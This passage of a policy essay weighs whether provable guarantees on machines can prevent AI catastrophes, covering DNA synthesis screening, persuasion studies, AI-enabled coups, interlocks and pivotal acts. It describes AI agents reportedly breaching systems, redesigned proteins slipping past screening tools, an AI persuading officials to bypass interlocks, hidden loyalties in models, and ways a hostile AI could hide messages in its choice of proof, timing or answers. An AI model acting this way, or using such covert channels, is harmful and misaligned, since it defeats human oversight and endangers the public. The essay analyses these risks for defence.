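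Other cases are less certain. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a reported breach. In *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, Townsend (2026) writes that an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and then reached personal data. If so, a proof might have stopped the attack at the second step. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) writes that agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. A developer should not keep its weights in its business systems, but the report shows why a proof about the developer's own code would cover only part of what an attacker can reach.

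These incidents can't yet be turned into a percentage like Verizon's. The security company Manifold has collected 59 public reports of agents that took harmful actions their operators didn't intend, between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) says only 24 per cent of these reports fully disclosed the root cause. For the rest, outsiders can't reliably tell whether the agent found a flaw that a proof would have excluded or a password that somebody had left exposed.

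## Can guarded laboratory machines prevent an engineered pandemic?

Unlike a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic requires biological material. An AI may help design a pathogen, but someone still has to make it. One way to begin is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence. A customer can send the sequence to a supplier and receive the molecules, or make them in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical object. Proofs about machines should therefore have their best chance of preventing an engineered pandemic at this step.

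### Three claims about one machine

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". They didn't specify in that passage what the proof would establish. People have since debated at least three different claims, and critics have often attacked one while advocates defended another.

Omohundro's claim is the most modest. In early 2025 he replied to critics that he and Tegmark had not proposed software that works out which sequences are safe for people. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes only sequences on the list, whatever the request. The theorem involves no biology, only comparing strings of letters, which is nearly as closed a problem as the 8-bit adder. The proof holds only if the hardware works, nobody has tampered with the list, and the chemistry produces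 the sequence the software specified.

Ammann claimed more in her January 2025 reply to critics. She thinks a model could show that a particular virus cannot infect people, without predicting how ill anyone would become. The model would check that no protein the virus encodes can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If a virus has ten proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein, the model would need to check 30,000 pairs. A computer could easily do that many checks, provided someone has a reliable way to do one.

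The most ambitious claim is that software can predict whether a sequence would harm people in any way. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this would require simulating a virus inside a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois had simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need a detailed description of the body. Google scientists had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

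Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about this claim, which does come from Tegmark and Omohundro. The same passage says that an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". But Omohundro no longer defends that reading for the synthesiser, and the other two claims don't depend on it.

### Which objections hit which claim

Dickson's simulation argument doesn't apply to the approved list, since a machine that compares letters needs no model of the body. It mostly doesn't apply to Ammann's proposal either. She replied that predicting how many times a patient will cough would take that much detail, but showing that a virus can't get into a cell would not. Her model is a sound over-approximation, like the pump engineers' interval for rising pressure.

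Hatfield-Dodds makes a different point that does apply to her argument. He says that biologists don't know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA, and that they recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known reason. A sound model of infection has to include every way into a cell. If biologists have overlooked one, the proof fails in the same way as the proof about the pump did when a contractor connected a second pump that nobody had modelled. Testing a virus against all known surface proteins can't show that the list is complete.

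Ammann accepts that her check would also rule out gene therapies that work by entering human cells. She suggests building up a store of antibodies and letting machines make a risky sequence only if an antibody against it exists. Hospitals would need to be able to produce the antibodies, and a monitoring network would look for the sequences in the environment. She says this is beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, a proof about infection would not cover toxins, which can kill without infecting anyone.

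One of Dickson's objections does apply to the approved list. Even if a laboratory buys a synthesiser that comes with a valid proof, it is hard to confirm that the machine matches the design the proof covers. Its circuits may differ from that design, or the manufacturer may have left a hidden way around the check. An inspector would have to take the machine apart and compare it with the full design, and knowledge of the design would also help someone trying to defeat the machine. Hardware that erases its keys, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, would help against a customer who opens the case, but not if the factory built the machine wrong.

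### What an approved list would cost researchers

The approved list is the easiest of the three to prove, but probably the hardest for biologists to work with. A sequence of 100 letters has about 10⁶⁰ (4¹⁰⁰) possible forms, and much of biology consists of trying ones that nobody has made before. If a laboratory wanted to test 1,000 new variants of an enzyme in one experiment and the board spent ten minutes on each, the review would take one person more than four working weeks.

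The board could save time by approving whole groups, such as all variants of that enzyme. But it would then need reason to believe that every member of the group is harmless, and the list was supposed to keep that biological judgement out of the machine. The newest work would be delayed most. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI is helping scientists create sequences less obviously related to anything in nature. Those sequences could become new medicines, but none of them would be on a list.

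An approved list would suit a machine that makes the same few products every day, such as the ingredients of a hospital's diagnostic tests. Research laboratories would need a quick way to get exceptions, and a person would have to decide each one.

Suppliers currently make whatever a customer orders unless it resembles a known danger. Engineers could prove that a machine refuses everything on a list of known dangers. Such a machine would hinder research much less than one that makes only what is known to be safe, but the guarantee would be much weaker because the list can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

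### How well does screening work today?

According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), suppliers in the main industry consortium compare each order with lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, and staff review any order that the software flags. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* adds that suppliers also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. These checks depend on a dangerous sequence resembling one already on the lists.

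Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested that assumption in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025). They used AI to redesign harmful proteins, changing the sequences but keeping the shape, and possibly the function, much the same. They started from 72 proteins (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*) and used three openly available models to produce 76,080 sequences (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025), which they ran through four screening tools.

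The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins, but thousands of the redesigned versions got through. After the developers patched the software, the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions that computer models rated most likely to work.

The team worked only on computers and made none of the harmful proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later laboratory experiment with harmless stand-ins. The results were fairly reassuring, as they suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to change a protein enough to escape the patched software while keeping it working.

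In July 2026 much the same team gave the four patched tools a harder test. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern from the earlier study, most of them redesigned, and 1,036 harmless controls into short fragments, then checked whether the tools could still recognise the dangerous ones. Two tools did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that patched tools work against the design software now in wide use. They also expect this kind of screening to get worse as design software improves, and say that tools that predict what a sequence does are not ready to replace it.

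The 97 per cent is therefore a test result for sequences produced by three AI models, and doesn't guarantee the same result for the next model. Like the owners of ordinary software, suppliers patch each flaw after somebody finds it. They have one advantage over software owners, because a person who places several suspicious orders in search of a gap is likely to set off an alarm before finding one.

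Good software also doesn't help if a supplier doesn't run it or ignores its warnings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that screening can fail for reasons other than redesigned sequences, and cites an audit by Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made public in 2024. The team ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. The audit came before the patches and tested suppliers' whole procedures, including their checks on customers. Its result is the more worrying of the two because a better algorithm would fix only part of the problem.

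*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one supplier in ten could still fail those tests. Sentinel Bio also wants outsiders to be unable to tell which suppliers those are, so that an attacker has to guess and will probably guess wrong. Advocates of proofs, by contrast, usually want a defence that anyone can inspect. Such secrecy matters less for a machine with a verified list, since an attacker gains little by knowing exactly how it works.

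### What forecasters expect from safeguards

Nobody can measure how many pandemics screening prevents, so the available numbers are people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

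The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against users who try to talk them out of their safety rules, and if major economies required suppliers to screen customers and orders.

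If the yearly chance stayed the same for ten years, 1.25 per cent would add up to about 12 per cent and 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. On these figures, the two safeguards together remove roughly nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. This is encouraging for guarding the choke point, but the 0.4 per cent figure combines the effects of screening and the AI companies' safeguards. The companies may also be unable to provide their part of the protection. ARIA has already dropped its assumption that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation. If such AI does circulate openly, suppliers' screening would have to prevent more of the risk on its own.

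The experts were also imagining ordinary screening required by law, not synthesisers with machine-checked proofs. And an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than one from which whole societies might not recover.

These forecasts are judgements, and the same institute has shown that such judgements can be far off. Most people in the survey thought that no AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares their predictions with the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would finish all three using only the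 internet, and 27 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference between the groups that could easily be chance. The forecasts about screening may also be wrong, and it's hard to say in which direction.

### Who has to screen?

The United States first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, it made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was still unclear whether a replacement existed.

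The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on one in *Science*, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST, the standards agency responsible, will get the money to do the work in time.

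A privately funded customer can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can close this gap, and that a law has already been drafted. A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). California was considering its own bill in July.

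Many suppliers want such a law. Gammack says that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a competitor who skips it may get the sale. He has an interest here, because a firm that already screens would gain if its rivals had to do the same, but his account of the incentives is plausible. A supplier that installed an approved list would lose far more orders than one that screens for known dangers, so it would need legal protection even more.

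Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. But a supplier that sells only at home, or a government with its own synthesisers, would not have that reason to change.

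### Old machines and trusted people

Verification would probably be most useful for benchtop synthesisers. A supplier's staff can look at a strange order, but a machine in a private laboratory has only the check its manufacturer built in. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends tamper-resistant screening inside the devices, with regular updates and a way to confirm who is using them. Engineers could prove that such a machine never starts without checking the current screening list.

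The new American policy, however, covers only newly made synthesisers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use, which their owners could keep using or sell. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy old machines back. She also notes that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so an attacker might not need a synthesiser. Even a well-verified machine cannot detect what its user has bought from somebody else.

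Engineers can't prove that a machine follows a screening rule until somebody writes the rule, and biologists disagree about which sequences it should list as dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes tools, based on lists of known dangers, that flag harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism and miss hazardous ones that don't resemble anything listed. Governments have also struggled to write a better rule. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that an American standard was due to change on 13 October from judging sequences by what they resemble to judging them by what they do. Eleven days before the change, officials had not issued the guidance that would tell suppliers how to apply it.

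A board member who takes a bribe could also put a dangerous sequence on the approved list, and the theorem would still be true. Requiring several signatures for each change would stop one corrupt member, but not a government that appoints the whole board.

Checks on DNA orders can't stop someone who already has access to a dangerous pathogen. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had authorised access to the bacteria and didn't need to order DNA. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from one person to another, but other laboratories keep viruses that do.

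## Can a guarantee cover what people choose to do?

Critics of narrow guarantees think most routes to an AI catastrophe involve people doing things they are allowed to do. A corrupt board member, or a scientist with a key to the freezer, can similarly defeat a laboratory's security without breaking any part of it. People may cause the harm because an AI persuaded them, because they want power, because they fear an enemy or because AI is cheaper than their staff. Removing software flaws and guarding synthesisers would leave these routes open, because every machine involved could meet its specification. Hatfield-Dodds has complained that guarantees look feasible in closed domains but are urgently needed in others.

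### Where a person decides

Suppose a power company lets an AI advise its control room. The AI tells the operator on duty that a generator must go back on the grid within seconds or the city will lose power. The operator has valid credentials and full authority to give the order, so what happens next depends mainly on whether the operator believes the AI. Callers already talk help desks into resetting passwords, and an AI could be more persuasive and have more technical knowledge.

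Leaders who want to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many other people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that a government later deploys. A small group, such as the executives of a leading AI company, could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover. In each case, people choose to try to seize power, and the AI may do exactly what they want.

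Wars also start with decisions. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm; the satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect states to face growing pressure to give AI more power over defence, since a state that relies on people may fall behind one that doesn't. A government might therefore make the dangerous decision years before a crisis, by replacing officers like Petrov with AI because it considers them too slow.

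*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about a slower loss of control, in which nobody attacks and no AI rebels. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and their spending influences what companies produce. Governments can't entirely ignore the people they need as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, this dependence weakens. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes may be an early example, as they tend to respond less to their citizens.

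Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a ministry can save money by automating its permits. Repairing one system can also weaken another. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

The most awkward claim for narrow guarantees is that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system meets its specification. This objection comes partly from an insider, since Ammann co-wrote the paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, or voters rebelled when the first large group of workers lost their jobs, the drift might stop before it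 became irreversible. But that wouldn't make proofs about machines any more useful, because a rebellion is also a human choice, which such proofs don't cover.

### How persuasive is AI?

The operator example depends on AI being good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

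Relative to that group, ordinary people moved their partners' ratings by an average of 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

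Coaching didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance. But when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

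In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable. The conversations were also between strangers, over text, about questions on which people may reasonably change their minds. Nobody had to break a rule or endanger a machine they were responsible for. An operator with training and colleagues would probably be harder to persuade than a survey participant giving away part of £1.

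The fading matters less for an operator than for an election, because the operator only has to stay convinced until the order goes out. An AI can also approach many people. If each of 100 officials had a 2 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). That is dangerous if any one of them could cause the disaster alone. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with bad objectives might target the people who audit them.

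The result for the slowed-down AI suggests a defence that fits narrow guarantees well. Engineers could put a verified device between an advisory AI and the control room that passes at most 50 words every 90 seconds. They wouldn't need to define persuasion or predict who would be persuaded. The device could enforce the limit exactly, whereas the models in the experiment only loosely followed the researchers' instructions about message length. But a slowed AI would still be roughly as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it would be less useful in an emergency. The operator could also bypass the device by consulting another AI on a phone.

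### What it means for a system to be safe

Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. As an exercise, he suggests writing a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread genetic changes through wild populations. Whether one of Esvelt's experiments is safe depends on who will read the results, what they can do with them and whether a regulator is paying attention, and a proof about the laboratory's machines covers little of this.

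Wei Dai asks what a guarantee of secure property would mean. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress and an AI offers him a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. He gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's. The fortress is still intact and legally his, but it's hard to say he has kept his property in any sense he would have cared about. The AI might instead do the same to one of his robot servants, so that the robot gradually starts to work for the AI while believing it works for him. Dai doubts that anyone can define this kind of subversion, in a person or a machine, without referring to their goals, which nobody knows how to write into a specification.

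Omohundro answered in 2024 that society should first secure its basic mechanisms, such as voting, banking and communication, and leave the deeper philosophical problems for later. He also suggested formalising new mechanisms, such as quadratic voting, in which people buy votes on an issue and n votes cost n² credits. Dai replied that proving such a system correct is much less ambitious than making society safe from superhuman AI. Omohundro said that this narrower goal was only for the initial stage, because more advanced social contracts would need hardware and software that everyone could trust.

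Dai is right that the initial stage leaves out a lot. A proof could establish that the announced result equals the sum of the votes cast, but it would still hold if an AI had persuaded every voter to abolish elections. However, his argument counts against specifications that mention people's goals or judgement, and many useful specifications don't.

### An interlock that ignores who is asking

In the operator's case, the dangerous order is to close the circuit breaker that connects the generator to the grid. If the generator's alternating current is out of step with the grid's at that moment, the sudden force can wreck the machine. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated this in 2007 when they destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by opening and closing its breaker at the wrong moments.

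Engineers measure the mismatch as an angle, from 0 degrees (perfectly in step) to 180 degrees (exactly opposed). Suppose the generator can tolerate 15 degrees. A device called an interlock sits between the control room and the breaker, and blocks any command to close the breaker unless its gauge shows 10 degrees or less and the two frequencies differ by at most 0.1 hertz. The gauge can be wrong by 1 degree. The breaker takes a tenth of a second to close, and if the frequencies stay within 0.1 hertz of each other, the angle can grow by up to 3.6 degrees in that time (0.1 × 360 × 0.1). The true angle when the contacts meet is therefore at most 14.6 degrees (10 + 1 + 3.6).

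As with the pump, the proof covers any command from anyone, including the company's chief executive or an operator whom an AI has frightened. In 2025 a critic asked how anybody could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Assuming that people might give any command is one, and it is sufficient for a specification that mentions only the angle.

This answers part of the objection well, because the generator survives even if the AI completely convinces the operator.

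The method is much weaker when the same command can be right or disastrous. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 opened breakers to cut off their victims' power. In February 2021, grid operators in Texas ordered power cuts to large numbers of homes to keep the whole grid from collapsing. An interlock that never let anyone black out a city would have blocked both the attack and the Texas cuts. Engineers could allow large cuts only when the grid's frequency has dropped, which is a measurable sign that demand exceeds supply. But operators also cut power for reasons that the frequency doesn't show, such as a wildfire near a line. Somebody has to be able to order those cuts, and an AI can try to influence them.

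### The official who can remove it

The power company also needs someone who can take an interlock out of service. If a broken gauge always showed 40 degrees, the interlock would keep a healthy generator off the grid until somebody intervened. Suppose an AI gives the official in charge a detailed and almost entirely accurate report claiming that a batch of interlocks is faulty and will cause a blackout. The official orders technicians to wire around the interlocks, and once they do, the next command to close goes straight to the breaker.

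The theorem is still true, but it assumes that every command passes through the interlock, and now none does. People have removed similar protections for weaker reasons. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled several automatic safety systems to carry out a test.

The company can make removing the interlocks slower and more visible, though no further proof about them would help. It could require signatures from people in different departments, or a three-day wait while engineers inspect one of the supposedly faulty devices. Because the interlocks are physically wired in, an attacker who might otherwise need only one password to wreck 50 generators has to get technicians sent to 50 sites, and any of those technicians might ask questions. This protection largely disappears if the company lets one official switch off all the interlocks remotely.

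An interlock that nobody could remove would protect against an official who is persuaded to remove it. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-proof hardware is a step in that direction, and Omohundro sees a benefit in devices that hold several parties to an agreement even when one would prefer to back out. But an unremovable device also makes any error in its specification permanent. If the manufacturer set the limit at 1 degree by mistake, the generator might hardly ever run again. A sensible company would refuse to buy such a device, which would leave its generator without an interlock.

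A guarantee can limit what people can do with a protected device, but it can't stop them from bypassing the device, removing it or never installing it. The remaining risk depends on who is able to do those things. A control-room operator usually can't rewire a substation, so an interlock there protects well against an operator who has been persuaded to do something dangerous. It protects poorly against the company's owners, and hardly at all against a government that can order the owners to comply.

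### Armies, missiles and signatures

Verified devices could make some coups harder. Suppose an army's armed drones need cryptographic signatures from both the defence ministry and a court before they can operate inside the country. Checking two signatures is easy to specify, unlike deciding whether an order is lawful. If a small verified program controls the drone's weapon release, an AI with a hidden loyalty can't fire the weapon without the signatures. That matters because nobody can currently prove that a large neural network contains no hidden loyalty. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds, who disagree about much else, largely agree that formal reasoning about model weights is intractable.

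The rule would stop a few officers or company insiders who lack the keys. A president who appoints both signatories could get round it, as a government could get round a biosafety board by appointing all its members. A president who controls the defence budget could also buy drones without the check. The rule would have to be in place before anyone plans a coup, and the leaders it would restrain often decide what the army buys.

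Nuclear weapons already have technical controls of this kind. In the United States, locks are supposed to prevent any launch without authorisation, but the president alone has the authority to order one. A perfectly verified lock would ensure that the order came from the president, but not that the order was wise or the warning behind it true. Engineers could build in an hour's delay between order and launch to allow time to discover a false alarm like the one in 1983. But a missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and a government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground is unlikely to accept the delay. Proofs can still prevent some wars by stopping intruders from forging a warning or an order.

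Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the four pathways to affect with a device. A government worried about it might require an official to sign every decision to refuse someone benefits, and engineers could prove that no refusal takes effect without a signature. If AI prepares 400 refusals a day for an official who works eight hours, the official has 72 seconds for each. After a few months in which the AI was nearly always right, most officials would probably sign without reading. The system would still meet its specification, even though the official no longer decided anything.

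The government could give officials more time by hiring more of them, but that costs money every year, and the same pressures that made it automate the office will push it to cut staff again. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make. Tamper-resistant logs could make those measurements more trustworthy, but somebody would still have to look at them and be willing to give up some efficiency in response.

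### An AI that can give only one answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI is free to talk to people. Ammann wants guarantees for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, because they may be able to model and exploit human psychology. Her rule requires the AI to prove that its answer is the only valid one. This leaves the AI at most one bit of choice, which would limit how much it could tell anyone.

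For example, a grid company might ask an AI what order to service 50 generators in. There are 50! possible orders, or about 2²¹⁴, so a free choice among them could carry 214 bits, enough for a coded message of about 26 characters. The company could instead ask for the cheapest order and add a rule for ties, such as alphabetical order, so that only one answer is correct.

Proving that a plan is the only correct one is harder than proving that it is acceptable, because the AI has to rule out all the others. Where that is impractical, the company could settle for a small number of acceptable plans. If there are eight, the AI's choice among them can convey up to three bits of information.

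Engineers would also have to block other ways for the AI to send hidden messages. A statement usually has many valid proofs, so an AI could hide a message in its choice of proof even when the answer is unique. The proof should therefore go only to the checker, which should output only whether the proof is valid. The AI could also signal through timing. If it can reply in any one of 1,024 distinguishable seconds, its choice can convey another ten bits, so the system should release all answers at a fixed time. Information also accumulates across questions. Over 1,000 questions, the choice to answer or decline could convey 1,000 bits, or 125 characters at eight bits each.

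One bit can also matter a great deal. An AI that answers questions about new weapons but declines questions about defences against them could change the course of a war without sending any hidden message. The limit applies to the AI's choices, not to the effects of its answers. If somebody asks for the design of a toxin and only one design meets the request, the AI chooses at most one bit of what it sends but still provides a complete recipe. An AI that helped write the question would also have some influence over which answer is the only correct one.

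Another advocate has suggested a looser method: training the AI to prefer simple solutions and to choose with equal probability among equally simple ones. A hostile AI would then find it harder to hide messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity. He thought a successful experiment would show only that nobody had yet found a way the method was unsafe, which is much less than a guarantee. The uniqueness rule gives a mathematical limit, but it applies to far fewer tasks.

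Many of the things people want from AI, such as advice about a treaty, a marriage or a job, have no single provably correct answer. The advocate who suggested the looser method accepts that very capable chatbots would be unsafe until researchers know how to give AI good values, but he argues that AI could still bring enormous economic growth through narrow tasks with agreed specifications. Another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work such tasks make up, and there is no good estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A one-bit limit would protect these people only if they stopped using the most capable chatbots or governments stopped companies from offering them.

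## Can narrow, verified AI stop others from building dangerous AI?

Suppose one AI company limits its AI to questions that have a single provable answer and has a checker inspect every proof. Its competitors can still sell AI without these restrictions. If one of their systems causes a catastrophe, the careful company's customers will suffer along with everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects very capable AI to kill everyone unless its builders learn to give it safe goals. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that building a weaker, harmless AI would not prevent this.

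### Too weak to help or too strong to be plainly safe

Because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the big developers all hold back, he argues, smaller ones will still gain it later. To prevent a catastrophe, a safe AI would therefore have to stop other developers from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky calls an action that does this a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend it, but says it only mildly overstates the power a real pivotal act would need.

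Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning nothing that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop others from building dangerous AI. A weak AI may be perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop other laboratories. In his view, an AI that could stop them would have to find plans that people could not have found and carry them out against opponents. Such a system could also kill everyone, so people would have to rely on its design for safety instead of its weakness. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the right properties and its operators maintain them.

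Narrow AI seems too weak to stop others from building dangerous AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and will not take over the world, but it hasn't slowed down anyone building general AI.

Advocates of proofs can partly answer this by proposing a gatekeeper, which would keep the output safe even if the AI were strong. Yudkowsky rejects a version of this idea. He argues that if a plan relies on facts about the world that only the AI knows, people can't work out what the plan will do, so they can't check any output that could save the world. A proof checker can do better than a person here, because it can confirm an argument that nobody has time to read. But for a pivotal act, the proof would have to cover how rival companies, governments and armies respond, which requires a model of people that narrow guarantees are meant to avoid.

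The dilemma is weaker if no single act has to stop the other developers. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, replying to *AGI Ruin* on this point, accepts that there are no pivotal weak acts but proposes that many institutions work together towards the same outcome. That would be safer than one laboratory planning to do it alone, because of how such a plan would affect other laboratories and militaries. The reply acknowledges that the joint approach requires solving a great many coordination problems. Verified AI might help with those by making restraint profitable or cheating visible.

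### Would anyone choose the restricted version?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that restricted AI can compete with generally capable AI. He welcomes AI-written verified software but objects to treating it as a replacement. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks it does best, so he thinks people will keep using unverified systems for those tasks and someone will have to deal with the risks.

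He also thinks that a restricted tool won't stay restricted. A user can turn it into an agent with a trivial loop: ask it for the best next action, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat.

Omohundro replied in early 2025 that people can give any problem they want solved to an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. The AI can use any amount of machine learning, but it doesn't need goals of its own. He agreed that tools easily become agents, so he wants infrastructure that they can't subvert. He added that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate, but that, judging by recent small models, a phone might soon be enough. This concession supports Hatfield-Dodds's argument, since no government could put a gatekeeper on every phone.

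"Any problem" is also far more than Dalrymple would claim. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he estimated that 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one solution is correct, but he gave no calculation behind the range. For a task to count, he said, people must be able to audit what would be a safety hazard in that use and add enough tie-breakers. For a protective mask, they might specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then rank some 50 further criteria, such as the smoothest possible shape, that matter little in themselves but leave the AI no choice.

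His range would come to between $1.5 trillion and $3.6 trillion of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces each year, enough to support several very large companies. But Dalrymple was describing what people could specify in principle, given enough time, and most of those specifications don't exist yet.

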